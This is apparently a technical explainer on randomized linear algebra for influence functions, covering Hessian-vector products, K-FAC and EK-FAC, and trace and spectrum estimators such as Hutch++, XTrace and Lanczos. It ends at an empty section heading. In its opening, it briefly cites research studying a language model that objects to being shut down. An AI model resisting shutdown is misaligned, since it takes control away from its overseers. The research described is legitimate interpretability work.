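# Randomized linear algebra for scaling gradient-based interpretability and influence functions

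## What must be computed, and why it cannot be computed directly

Gradient-based interpretability uses derivatives to study how a trained neural network's outputs would change if its parameters, internal states or training data were slightly different. The derivatives of a modern network form matrices too large to store, so researchers use randomized linear algebra, which approximates calculations with such matrices using random numbers.

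Influence functions are the best-known case. Frank Hampel's work in 1974 made them a standard tool in robust statistics for studying how a fitted model responds to changes in its data, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017. For a language model, an influence function scores each training document by its contribution to a chosen output. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues computed these scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They wanted to know, for instance, whether a model that objects to being shut down is splicing together passages from its training data or generalizing from them more abstractly.

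### Derivatives of a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which form a vector $\theta$ with $D$ entries. It maps an input $x$ to outputs $\hat y$. In a language model, these outputs are logits, one score for each word fragment that could come next. Training changes $\theta$ step by step to lower the loss $L$, which measures how badly the outputs fit the training data.

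The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$, contains its $D$ first derivatives, one per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased. Gradients show which parameters matter for a given output. They also make it possible to compare examples. If two examples have gradients that point the same way, a small training step on one also lowers the loss on the other.

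A Jacobian extends the idea to a function with several outputs. Its entry $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$. One useful Jacobian relates the network's outputs to its parameters. Another relates the activations of a late layer to those of an earlier one. It shows how a small change in the earlier layer would affect the later one, and researchers use it to study what an intermediate state contributes to the final answer.

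The Hessian $H$ is the $D \times D$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the $i$th entry of the gradient changes as parameter $j$ changes. The eigenvectors of $H$ are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves along its direction. A small change to the parameters along a direction with a large eigenvalue damages performance, while even a large change along one with a near-zero eigenvalue has little effect. The spectrum, the full set of eigenvalues, therefore indicates how many directions a trained network relies on.

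For a single example, the chain rule splits the Hessian into two terms:

$$H = J^\top H_{\hat y} J + \sum_c \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat y_c}\, \nabla^2_\theta\, \hat y_c .$$

$J$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and $H_{\hat y}$ is the small Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The sum on the right contains the network's own curvature, weighted by the remaining error. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ keeps $J^\top H_{\hat y} J$, averaged over the data, and drops the sum. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this amounts to replacing the network with a linear function of its parameters near their current values. $G$ has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, but the Hessian can have them even then.

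The Fisher matrix is the average of $g g^\top$ over many draws, where $g$ is the gradient for an input drawn from the training data and a label drawn from the model's own predicted distribution. It equals $G$ exactly for the softmax cross-entropy loss that language models use, as Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) note in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. Using the true training labels instead gives the "empirical Fisher", a different matrix that Grosse and colleagues warn has less favourable properties.

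All of these matrices compare parameters with parameters. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) compares inputs with inputs. For a network with one output $f$, its entry for two inputs is the inner product of their output gradients:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\, \nabla_\theta f(x').$$

A large entry of $K$ means that a training step that changes the output on $x$ will also change the output on $x'$, and the leading eigenvectors of $K$ pick out groups of inputs whose outputs change together. If the $N$ gradients form the rows of a matrix $J$, then the $N \times N$ kernel $K = JJ^\top$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the $D \times D$ matrix $J^\top J$, which for squared error is $N$ times the Gauss-Newton curvature matrix.

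### The influence score and what it predicts

Suppose that the parameters $\theta^\star$ minimize the average loss over $N$ training examples, and that one example $z$ then receives a little extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero. To first order this requires

$$H\,\Delta\theta + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta L(z) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta = -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

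Any measurable quantity $f$, such as the loss on a particular answer, shifts by $\nabla_\theta f^\top \Delta\theta$. Removing the example altogether corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, which reverses the sign. In practice researchers leave out the constant $1/N$ and replace $H$ with a better-behaved matrix, which gives the influence score

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = \nabla_\theta f^\top\, (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

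The score is the query gradient times the inverse of the damped curvature times the training gradient. If $f$ is the loss on an answer, a positive score means that removing $z$ would raise that loss, so $z$ supported the answer. Some papers use the opposite sign. The damping term $\lambda I$ adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of $G$, so the inverse exists even when some directions have zero curvature. The inverse gives more weight to agreement between the gradients along directions of low curvature than along directions of high curvature.

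Taken literally, the score predicts how $f$ would change if the model were retrained without the example. The derivation supports this interpretation when the loss has a single minimum and training has reached it, as in logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching one, to save money or avoid overfitting, so the gradient of the total loss is not zero. Training further from that point without the example mostly shows the effect of longer training, which obscures the effect of the deletion. The Hessian may also have negative eigenvalues, in which case its inverse moves the parameters in the wrong direction along the corresponding eigenvectors.

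Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much these problems matter. For each of several networks, they removed 20 training examples, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with the actual effects of removal. For a small multilayer perceptron trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was −0.55 when they retrained from scratch and 0.22 when they continued training from the trained weights. For a 20-layer residual network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.02. In a two-layer transformer, non-convergence contributed most to the mismatch.

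They also identified what the score does predict, an object they named the proximal Bregman response function. To define it, replace the training loss on each example with the loss minus its tangent at the current outputs $\hat y^s$:

$$D(\hat y, \hat y^s) = L(\hat y) - L(\hat y^s) - \nabla_{\hat y} L(\hat y^s)^\top (\hat y - \hat y^s).$$

For squared error this is half the squared distance between new and old outputs. The full objective adds a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$ for moving away from the current parameters $\theta^s$, and then lowers the weight of the example. Before that reweighting, the current parameters minimize the objective by construction, even if training has not converged. Subtracting the tangent also sets the error weights in the second term of the Hessian to zero, so the curvature at $\theta^s$ is exactly $G + \lambda I$. *Steering by Influence*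 (October 2026) concludes that the damped Gauss-Newton score is the exact influence for this new objective, not an approximation to the influence for the original one.

"Exact" here refers to an infinitesimal change in an example's weight. For full deletions, Bae and colleagues found correlations of 0.98 for the perceptron and 0.81 for the residual network, but a rank correlation of only 0.52 for LeNet, an early convolutional network. The score thus estimates how the model would change if an example were given less weight while the model's other predictions stayed close to their current values. That is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled data, but Grosse and colleagues say they do not address whether it captures the training phenomena that interest researchers in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, reports that the original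 form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

### The size of the problem

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient for one training example has 8 billion entries. At two bytes each (half precision), they take up 16 GB, the figure Heo and colleagues give. That is manageable for one example, but a million examples would need 16 million GB, so many methods shrink the gradients with random projections before storing them.

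The Hessian of the same model has $(8 \times 10^9)^2 = 6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. At two bytes each, they take up 128 exabytes, 8 billion times the size of the gradient. Because the Hessian is symmetric, only half of it needs to be stored, but that is still 64 exabytes. Standard methods for inverting an $n \times n$ matrix take on the order of $n^3$ operations, which here is about $5 \times 10^{29}$. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second would need about 16,000 years.

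### Multiplying by a matrix without storing it

Many calculations need the Hessian only as something to multiply a vector by. An algorithm that gets by with such products is a matrix-free method, and the product $Hv$ for a chosen vector $v$ is a Hessian-vector product (HVP). Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, began with the way the gradient changes after a small step of size $r$ along $v$:

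$$\nabla L(\theta + r v) = \nabla L(\theta) + r\,Hv + O(r^2).$$

Rearranging gives an estimate that needs only two gradients:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + r v) - \nabla L(\theta)}{r}.$$

The difficulty lies in choosing $r$. A large step lets in the neglected higher-order terms, while a small one means subtracting two nearly identical vectors and losing digits to rounding, a practical worry for models that run in 16-bit arithmetic. Pearlmutter's remedy was to let $r$ go to zero. The quotient then becomes an ordinary derivative,

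$$Hv = \frac{\partial}{\partial r}\, \nabla L(\theta + r v)\Big|_{r=0},$$

and the usual rules of calculus apply to every line of the program that computes the gradient. The result is exact apart from ordinary rounding, and it takes time and memory proportional to $D$ instead of $D^2$.

Modern software automates this differentiation. A network is a chain of layers, so its Jacobian is a product of layer Jacobians, $J_n \cdots J_2 J_1$. Forward mode computes the Jacobian-vector product $J_n \cdots J_1 v$ from right to left, starting with a change $v$ at the input and carrying it through the layers alongside the normal evaluation. Reverse mode computes the vector-Jacobian product $u^\top J_n \cdots J_1$ from left to right, starting with a vector $u$ at the output and working back, which requires the stored activations of every layer. Both modes only multiply matrices by vectors. Backpropagation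 is reverse mode applied to the loss, with $u = 1$.

An HVP combines two automatic differentiation passes. One can apply forward mode to the program that computes the gradient, which gives Pearlmutter's derivative. Alternatively, one can compute the scalar $v^\top \nabla L$ and backpropagate through it, since its gradient is $Hv$ when $v$ is constant. A Gauss-Newton product takes a forward-mode pass to compute $Jv$, a multiplication by the small matrix $H_{\hat y}$, and a reverse-mode pass to multiply the result by $J^\top$.

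A network with two weights is small enough to check by hand. Let the output be $uw$, the target 7 and the loss $\tfrac12 (uw - 7)^2$, with $u = 2$ and $w = 1$. The error is $e = uw - 7 = -5$, and the gradient is $(ew,\, eu) = (-5, -10)$. Take $v = (1, 1)$, so both weights grow at rate 1. By the product rule $uw$ grows at rate $w + u = 3$, and so does $e$. Differentiating each entry of the gradient in the same way gives

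$$Hv = (3 \cdot w + e \cdot 1,\;\; 3 \cdot u + e \cdot 1) = (3 - 5,\; 6 - 5) = (-2, 1).$$

Using the full Hessian, with rows $(1, -3)$ and $(-3, 4)$, gives the same answer. The two-gradient formula with $r = 0.01$ gives $(-1.96, 1.05)$, which has a small but noticeable error.

The example also shows why practitioners prefer the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. The curvature along $v$ is $v^\top H v = -2 + 1 = -1$, which is negative because the network is still far from its target. Dropping the terms that contain $e$ gives the Gauss-Newton product $Gv = (3, 6)$ and a positive curvature of 9. But $G$ has rows $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and eigenvalues 5 and 0, so it has no inverse. Damping of 0.1 raises the eigenvalues to 5.1 and 0.1. The inverse then multiplies the steep direction by about 0.2 and the flat direction by 10, and the factor of 10 depends entirely on the choice of damping.

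Measured times are close to the theoretical prediction. In a 2024 benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, Dagréou and colleagues timed HVPs for an image network (ResNet-34), a vision transformer and the language model BERT. With the JAX library, one HVP took two to three times as long as a gradient. With PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the vision transformer and BERT, which Dagréou and colleagues tentatively attribute to an interface that was still immature.

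One product reveals only one combination of the Hessian's columns, and recovering the whole matrix would take $D$ of them. Useful algorithms have to manage with far fewer. Iterative eigenvalue solvers find the largest eigenvalues that way, and random probe vectors give estimates of the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. Influence scores need the inverse, and one common method, LiSSA, approaches it by repeating the step

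$$r_j = b + \bigl(I - \alpha (G + \lambda I)\bigr)\, r_{j-1},$$

where $b$ is the query gradient and $\alpha$ a small step size. If the sequence settles, then $\alpha r_j$ equals $(G + \lambda I)^{-1} b$. Each step costs one product with $G$, estimated on a small batch of data, and accurate answers often take thousands of steps. A single solution serves for every training example, because only inner products with the training gradients remain, but each new query requires another.

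Exact inversion may be possible for some architectures. *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (Rahimi, 2026) describes an exact method whose time and storage grow linearly with the number of layers. As the title indicates, the method suits deep, narrow networks, but large language models have very wide layers.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The other way to obtain an inverse is to assume that the curvature has a simple form. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC to speed up training, and the method has since become a standard tool for influence scores.

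Consider one linear layer that turns an activation vector $a$ of length $M$ into $s = Wa$, of length $P$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient with respect to $s$, computed with labels sampled from the model. The gradient for the weights is the outer product $\delta a^\top$. Stacked column by column into a vector, it becomes the Kronecker product $a \otimes \delta$, which multiplies each entry of $a$ by the whole of $\delta$. The layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix is therefore

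$$G_{\text{layer}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\bigr] \approx \mathbb{E}[aa^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] = A \otimes S.$$

K-FAC treats different layers as independent, which sets every block of $G$ that links two layers to zero. Within each layer, it also treats activations and output gradients as independent, so it can replace the average of a product with a product of averages.

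A layer with $M = P = 4{,}096$ has about 17 million weights, so its exact block has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, while the factors $A$ and $S$ have about 34 million in total. The factors also make inversion easier. If a vector of weights is arranged as a matrix $V$ with the same shape as $W$, multiplying it by $(A \otimes S)^{-1}$ gives $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$, so $A$ and $S$ need to be inverted only once for all queries.

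Damping spoils this arrangement, because $A \otimes S + \lambda I$ is no longer a Kronecker product, as *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) points out. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, avoids the difficulty and also improves the fit. It computes the eigenvectors $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ of the two factors and combines them into a basis $Q = Q_A \otimes Q_S$. K-FAC would take products of the factors' eigenvalues as the curvatures along these directions. EK-FAC measures them instead, by expressing sampled gradients $g$ in the basis and averaging the squares:

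$$\Lambda_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q^\top g)_i^2\bigr], \qquad (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx Q\,(\Lambda + \lambda I)^{-1} Q^\top.$$

Damping now just adds $\lambda$ to each measured eigenvalue.

To see what the correction does, suppose a layer has a single weight, with $a = 1$ and $\delta = 0$ for half the inputs and $a = 0$ and $\delta = 1$ for the other half. The weight's gradient $a\delta$ is always zero, and so is the true curvature. K-FAC multiplies the averages of $a^2$ and $\delta^2$, which gives $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. EK-FAC averages the squared gradient and gets zero. In larger layers the correction is only partial, because EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and, as Heo and colleagues point out, does not model the off-diagonal terms in that basis. It also omits the links between layers.

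### Sampling error and structural error

Two kinds of error run through all of these methods, and they respond differently to extra computing. Sampling error arises because an algorithm uses a limited number of random probes or data points, and it shrinks as that number grows. Dereziński and Mahoney (2024), in *Recent and Upcoming Developments in Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra for Machine Learning*, give a typical bound. If one approximates the product of two matrices $B$ and $C$ from $s$ suitably sampled column-row pairs, the expected error is at most

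$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\, \lVert B \rVert_F \lVert C \rVert_F ,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The Fisher matrix is a product of this kind, a matrix of gradients times its own transpose. Halving the bound takes four times as many samples.

Structural error comes from a simplifying assumption, and taking more samples does not remove it. Its size depends on the network and on the target quantity. For linear regression with squared error, Dangel and colleagues show that the Gauss-Newton matrix is exactly a Kronecker product, so K-FAC's factorization introduces no structural error in that case. Replacing the Hessian with $G + \lambda I$ introduces structural error if the target is the result of retraining, but not if it is the proximal Bregman response.

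Repeating a calculation with more probes gives a fair idea of the sampling error but not of the structural error, which shows up only in a comparison with an exact calculation or a retrained model. In the single-weight layer, a million more inputs would bring K-FAC's two averages closer to one half and its curvature estimate closer to one quarter, but the structural error would remain.

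## Theorems on estimating traces and spectra from random probes

Sampling error is easiest to study for the trace, where exact formulas exist. Besides being the sum of the eigenvalues, the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a curvature matrix it measures the total curvature over all directions. Traces of functions of a matrix give more detail. If the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ has eigenvalues $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$ is the damping, then

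$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl[G\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\bigr] = \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + \lambda}.$$

Each direction adds almost 1 to this sum if its curvature is far above $\lambda$, and almost 0 if its curvature is far below. The sum, called the effective dimension, is therefore a smooth count of the directions whose curvature is large compared with the damping.

Computing the trace of an $n \times n$ matrix exactly from matrix-vector products takes $n$ products, one for each diagonal entry. This is impractical when $n$ is in the billions, but a few random probe vectors often give a good estimate.

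### The Girard–Hutchinson estimator

Let $z$ be a random vector whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The average of $z_i z_j$ is then 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. One product gives $Az$, and an inner product with $z$ gives

$$z^\top A z = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, z_i z_j, \qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[z^\top A z\bigr] = \sum_i A_{ii} = \operatorname{tr} A .$$

The Girard–Hutchinson estimator is the average of $z^\top A z$ over $s$ independent probes $z$. Girard proposed it in 1987 using probes with Gaussian entries, and Hutchinson suggested entries of $+1$ or $-1$ two years later.

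With $\pm 1$ entries, $z_i^2$ is always 1, so the diagonal of a symmetric matrix contributes no noise:

$$z^\top A z = \operatorname{tr} A + 2\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\, z_i z_j .$$

Each $z_i z_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and different pairs are uncorrelated. So the variance of one estimate is $4\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}^2$, twice the sum of all the squared off-diagonal entries.

Take the matrix

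$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The probe $(1, 1)$ gives $Az = (3, 4)$ and an estimate of 7. The probe $(1, -1)$ gives $Az = (1, -2)$ and an estimate of 3. Negating a probe doesn't change the estimate, so the estimate is 3 or 7 with equal probability. Its mean is 5, the true trace, and its variance is 4.

Gaussian probes do worse here. Their distribution is the same in every direction, so one can write the estimate in the basis of eigenvectors as $\sum_i \mu_i g_i^2$, where the $g_i$ are independent standard Gaussians and $\mu_i$ now denotes the eigenvalues of $A$. Each $g_i^2$ has variance 2, which makes the total variance $2\sum_i \mu_i^2 = 2\lVert A \rVert_F^2$, or 30 for the matrix above. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, a survey, also give the formula for probes drawn uniformly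 from a sphere of radius $\sqrt n$:

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl[z^\top A z\bigr] = \frac{2n}{n+2} \sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2 ,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average eigenvalue. That is 2.5 in the example. Because every spherical probe has the same length, only the spread of the eigenvalues around their average causes noise. The survey recommends spherical or $\pm 1$ probes over Gaussian ones for plain trace estimation.

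Sampling diagonal entries at random, which is the same as probing with scaled coordinate vectors, also gives an unbiased estimate of the trace. But if a few entries account for most of the trace, most samples miss them. Multiplying by a dense random vector mixes all the entries into every sample.

Averaging $s$ probes divides the variance by $s$, so the typical error falls as $1/\sqrt{s}$ and each extra decimal digit takes a hundred times as many products. How many probes a given accuracy requires depends on the spectrum. If $A$ has no negative eigenvalues, all three kinds of probe satisfy

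$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}}{(\operatorname{tr} A)^2} \le \frac{2}{s}\, \frac{\sum_i \mu_i^2}{\bigl(\sum_i \mu_i\bigr)^2}.$$

The last fraction is $1/n$ when all the eigenvalues are equal and close to 1 when one of them dominates. With a million equal eigenvalues, a single Gaussian probe has a typical error of 0.14%. With one dominant eigenvalue, the typical error is 141%, and reducing it to 1% takes 20,000 probes.

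Negative eigenvalues make the relative error worse, because they cancel positive ones in the trace but not in the variance. The Hessian of the two-weight network in the previous section has rows $(1, -3)$ and $(-3, 4)$. Its trace is also 5, but each $\pm 1$ probe gives either $-1$ or 11. When a Hessian's positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancel, the relative error can be very large even with many probes.

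Because the probes are independent, users can estimate the sampling error of the average from the spread of the individual estimates. Very few probes are enough for a rough estimate of a matrix's size. For any matrix $B$, the square root of the average of $\lVert Bz \rVert^2$ over three Gaussian probes is within a factor of ten of the Frobenius norm $\lVert B \rVert_F$ with a probability of at least 99.9%.

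### Origins in statistics and physics

Hutchinson was working on smoothing splines, flexible curves or surfaces fitted to data with a penalty on roughness. A standard way to set the penalty's strength requires the trace of the "influence matrix", which turns the observed data into fitted values. This trace is the effective number of parameters in the fit, and it has the same form as the effective dimension above. Physicists had used random vectors to estimate traces earlier. Epperly and colleagues cite a 1975 quantum physics paper by Alben and others.

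In lattice quantum chromodynamics, physicists simulate quarks and gluons on a grid of points in space and time. They need traces that involve the inverse of an enormous sparse matrix, so each random "noise vector" requires solving a linear system. To get more from each solution, they developed partitioning, or dilution, which the survey attributes to a 1994 paper by Bernardson, McCarty and Thron. They divide the coordinates into groups and use $\pm 1$ vectors that are nonzero in only one group at a time. Matrix entries that link different groups then add no noise. If each coordinate of the small matrix above forms its own group, the estimates are 2 and 3, which sum to the exact trace.

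The gain is large when big off-diagonal entries link only nearby coordinates, as they often do in physics, because each group can then consist of coordinates that are far apart. In a neural network, the layers could serve as groups. Using one probe per layer would remove the noise from the blocks that link layers without assuming, as K-FAC does, that those blocks are zero. However, it would multiply the number of matrix-vector products by the number of layers.

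### Hutch++: capturing the large eigenvalues

Dilution requires knowing where the large entries are. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, gave a method that needs no such knowledge. With a budget of $m$ products, it works as follows:

1. Multiply $A$ by $m/3$ random vectors and compute an orthonormal basis $Q$ for the results. Multiplication by $A$ stretches vectors most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so $Q$ roughly covers those directions. (This is the first stage of a randomized SVD.)
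2. Multiply $A$ by the columns of $Q$ and compute $\operatorname{tr}(Q^\top A Q)$, the exact trace of the part of $A$ that $Q$ covers.
3. Draw $m/3$ new probes, subtract from each its component within $Q$, and use them to estimate the trace of the remainder.

The sum of the two parts is unbiased for any $Q$ because the new probes are independent of $Q$. A poor basis only makes the estimate noisier.

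Several earlier papers had combined projection and probing in this way, on the reasoning that it should help when a few eigenvalues make up nearly the whole trace. Meyer and colleagues proved that it reduces the worst-case cost for every matrix without negative eigenvalues. Suppose for simplicity that $Q$ captures the $k$ largest eigenvalues exactly. The next eigenvalue, $\mu_{k+1}$, is at most the average of those $k$, so it is at most $\operatorname{tr}(A)/k$. It follows that

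$$\sum_{i>k} \mu_i^2 \;\le\; \mu_{k+1} \sum_{i>k} \mu_i \;\le\; \frac{(\operatorname{tr} A)^2}{k} .$$

The standard deviation from probing the remainder $\ell$ times is then at most about $\operatorname{tr}(A)\sqrt{2/(k\ell)}$. With $k$ and $\ell$ both of order $1/\varepsilon$, the relative error is of order $\varepsilon$, whereas plain probing needs order $1/\varepsilon^2$ products in the worst case for the same accuracy. An approximate basis obtained from one multiplication of $A$ by random vectors preserves the result up to a constant.

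Epperly and colleagues give explicit constants. With Gaussian or spherical probes, a typical relative error of $\varepsilon$ takes at most $5/\varepsilon + 7$ products, while plain Gaussian probing takes $2/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. For an error of 1%, the first bound is 507 products and the second is 20,000, but for an error of 30% the two are about equal.

No algorithm that uses matrix-vector products can do much better in the worst case. Meyer and colleagues proved that, if the query vectors have limited precision, the number of products must grow at least as fast as $1/(\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon))$. A faster method would let two people compare two long lists of signs with less communication than is known to be necessary.

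For matrices with negative eigenvalues, the guarantee is weaker because it bounds the error relative to the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues, which can be much larger than the trace. Hutch++ also needs more memory because it has to keep the whole basis, whereas plain probing can discard each vector after use. The 1% guarantee above uses 201 basis vectors, which take up about 3.2 TB at half precision for a model with 8 billion parameters.

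### XTrace: using every probe twice

Hutch++ uses some random vectors only to build the basis and others only to probe the remainder. The best split depends on the spectrum, which the user may not know. *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (Persson, Cortinovis and Kressner, 2021) introduced a version that chooses the split as it runs, given a target error. It also introduced Nyström++, a one-pass version for matrices without negative eigenvalues.

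*XTrace* (Epperly, Tropp and Webber, 2023) removes Hutch++'s division of random vectors into those that build the basis and those that probe the remainder. It relies on the principle that, if random vectors are interchangeable, the unbiased estimator with the lowest variance treats them all alike. Averaging Hutch++ over every possible division would satisfy this principle, but the number of divisions grows exponentially. XTrace therefore uses only the most uneven ones. It leaves out one of $m/2$ random vectors, builds a basis from the others, and probes the remainder with the one left out. It repeats this for each vector and averages the $m/2$ results, so every vector is used for both purposes.

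The bases for the different omissions are so similar that XTrace can derive them all from a single basis, without a new set of products for each omission. It multiplies $A$ once by all the random vectors and once by an orthonormal basis for the resulting vectors, for a total of exactly $m$ products. The spread of the $m/2$ trace estimates also provides an error estimate, though a less rigorous one than for plain probing, because the trace estimates are not independent.

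A companion method, XNysTrace, applies to matrices without negative eigenvalues. It builds its low-rank approximation from the first set of products alone, so it can use twice as many random vectors for the same total number of products.

### Which spectra favour which method

The table shows how the choice of method affects the number of matrix-vector products needed for a typical error of 1% on a $5{,}000 \times 5{,}000$ matrix. The counts are calculated from the exact variance of Gaussian probes and the survey's upper bound for Hutch++.

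| Eigenvalues, $i = 1, \dots, 5000$ | Plain Gaussian probes | Hutch++ |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 4 | no saving |
| $1/\sqrt{i}$ | 10 | no saving |
| $1/i^2$ | about 8,000 | 42 |
| Only one nonzero | 20,000 | 2 (exact result) |

In the last two rows, plain probing takes more than the 5,000 products needed to compute the trace exactly. In the first two, no small group of eigenvalues is worth capturing. Meyer and colleagues tested random matrices of this size with eigenvalues $i^{-c}$ for several values of $c$. Hutch++ was far more accurate than plain probing when the eigenvalues fell quickly and about as accurate when they fell slowly.

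The survey's comparison shows the same pattern on a problem from physics, a chain of 12 quantum spins with a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ energy matrix $H$. The methods estimated the trace of $e^{-\beta H}$, where $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature. At high temperature all the states contribute almost equally, and every method reached about three digits of accuracy. At low temperature a few states dominate, and across 1,000 trials plain probing did worst, followed by Hutch++, Nyström++, XTrace and XNysTrace.

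Many spectra combine a few large eigenvalues with a cluster of similar smaller ones. After a method has captured the large ones, drawing the remaining probes from a sphere within the directions it has not captured helps, because the error of spherical probes does not depend on the average eigenvalue. The survey mentions an example from *Make the Most of What You Have* (Epperly, 2025) in which this change made Hutch++ ten times as accurate.

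### The Lanczos method and the spectral density

A trace is a single number, but similar products can reveal how the eigenvalues are distributed. The Lanczos method starts with a probe $z$, scales it to unit length to get $q_1$, and repeats

$$\beta_j\, q_{j+1} = A q_j - \alpha_j q_j - \beta_{j-1} q_{j-1}, \qquad \alpha_j = q_j^\top A q_j ,$$

where $\beta_0 = 0$ and $\beta_j$ is the number that gives $q_{j+1}$ unit length. This is a three-term recurrence, since it links three successive vectors. Each step subtracts the components of $Aq_j$ along only the last two vectors, but because $A$ is symmetric the result is perpendicular to all the earlier ones too, at least in exact arithmetic.

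After $k$ steps, the numbers $\alpha_j$ on the diagonal and $\beta_j$ on either side of it form a $k \times k$ tridiagonal matrix $T$. Even if $A$ has billions of rows, $T$ may have only a hundred, so finding its eigenvalues $\theta_j$ and unit eigenvectors $u_j$ is easy. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature places at each $\theta_j$ a weight $w_j$ equal to $\lVert z \rVert^2$ times the square of the first entry of $u_j$. For any smooth function $f$,

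$$z^\top f(A)\, z \approx \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, f(\theta_j) .$$

The two sides are equal if $f$ is a polynomial of degree less than $2k$. Averaging over probes estimates traces of the form $\operatorname{tr} f(A)$, such as the effective dimension. The same weights work for every $f$, so the same run also gives the spectral density. To plot it, researchers replace each weighted point with a narrow bump and add the bumps.

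For the small matrix above, the probe $(1, 1)$ gives $\alpha_1 = 3.5$, $\beta_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = 1.5$. The resulting $T$ has the same eigenvalues as $A$, 3.618 and 1.382, because two steps from this probe span the whole two-dimensional space. Their weights are 1.894 and 0.106, although each should be 1. The probe $(1, -1)$ gives the same eigenvalues with the weights reversed, so averaging over the two probes gives each eigenvalue a weight of exactly 1.

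Epperly and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the whole density. Rescale $A$ so that its eigenvalues lie between $-1$ and 1, and measure the average distance by which the estimated eigenvalues would have to move to match the true ones. The expected value of this distance is at most

$$\frac{18}{k-1} + \sqrt{\frac{\pi^2}{3sn}} .$$

With 8 billion eigenvalues and a single probe, the second term is 0.00002. The first is 0.18 after 100 steps, though the constant 18 is pessimistic. For a very large matrix, extra steps therefore reduce the bound far more than extra probes do. According to the survey, a single probe may not be enough for other measures of error or for the trace of a particular function.

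The rescaling matters if a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest, because most of the spectrum then occupies a tiny part of the interval and an average error of 0.01 could hide all its structure. In practice, Lanczos finds isolated large eigenvalues early and can then resolve the rest. Small damping $\lambda$ also makes approximation harder, because the function $\mu/(\mu + \lambda)$ then bends sharply near zero. The number of steps needed to approximate it grows roughly as $\sqrt{\mu_{\max}/\lambda}$, where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue.

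Rounding can also produce false duplicate eigenvalues. Once $T$ has an eigenvalue that closely matches one of $A$'s, the later vectors $q_j$ should have no component along the corresponding eigenvector. Rounding introduces a tiny component, and further steps amplify it until the method finds the same eigenvalue again. Anyone who counted the eigenvalues of $T$ would conclude that $A$ had several identical ones. The density is affected much less, because the copies share the original's weight. The usual remedy is to explicitly make each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, but that requires storing them. A hundred vectors for an 8-billion-parameter model take 1.6 TB at half precision.

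The kernel polynomial method avoids this problem. It grew out of computational physics around 1990, and condensed-matter physicists use it to find a material's density of states, the number of energy levels near each energy. It rescales the spectrum to lie between $-1$ and 1 and uses the Chebyshev polynomials $T_k(x) = \cos(k \arccos x)$, where $T_k$ is a function and not the matrix $T$. The vectors $v_k = T_k(A)z$ follow a recurrence with fixed coefficients,

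$$v_{k+1} = 2A v_k - v_{k-1},$$

and their inner products with $z$ estimate the traces of $T_k(A)$. Those traces are the coefficients of a series for the density. Cutting the series short creates false ripples and even negative densities, so the method shrinks the later coefficients, which removes the ripples but blurs the fine detail. It does not rely on the vectors being perpendicular, so it needs to keep only a few of them. Unlike Lanczos, it needs to know in advance an interval that contains every eigenvalue.

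### Orthogonal blocks of probes

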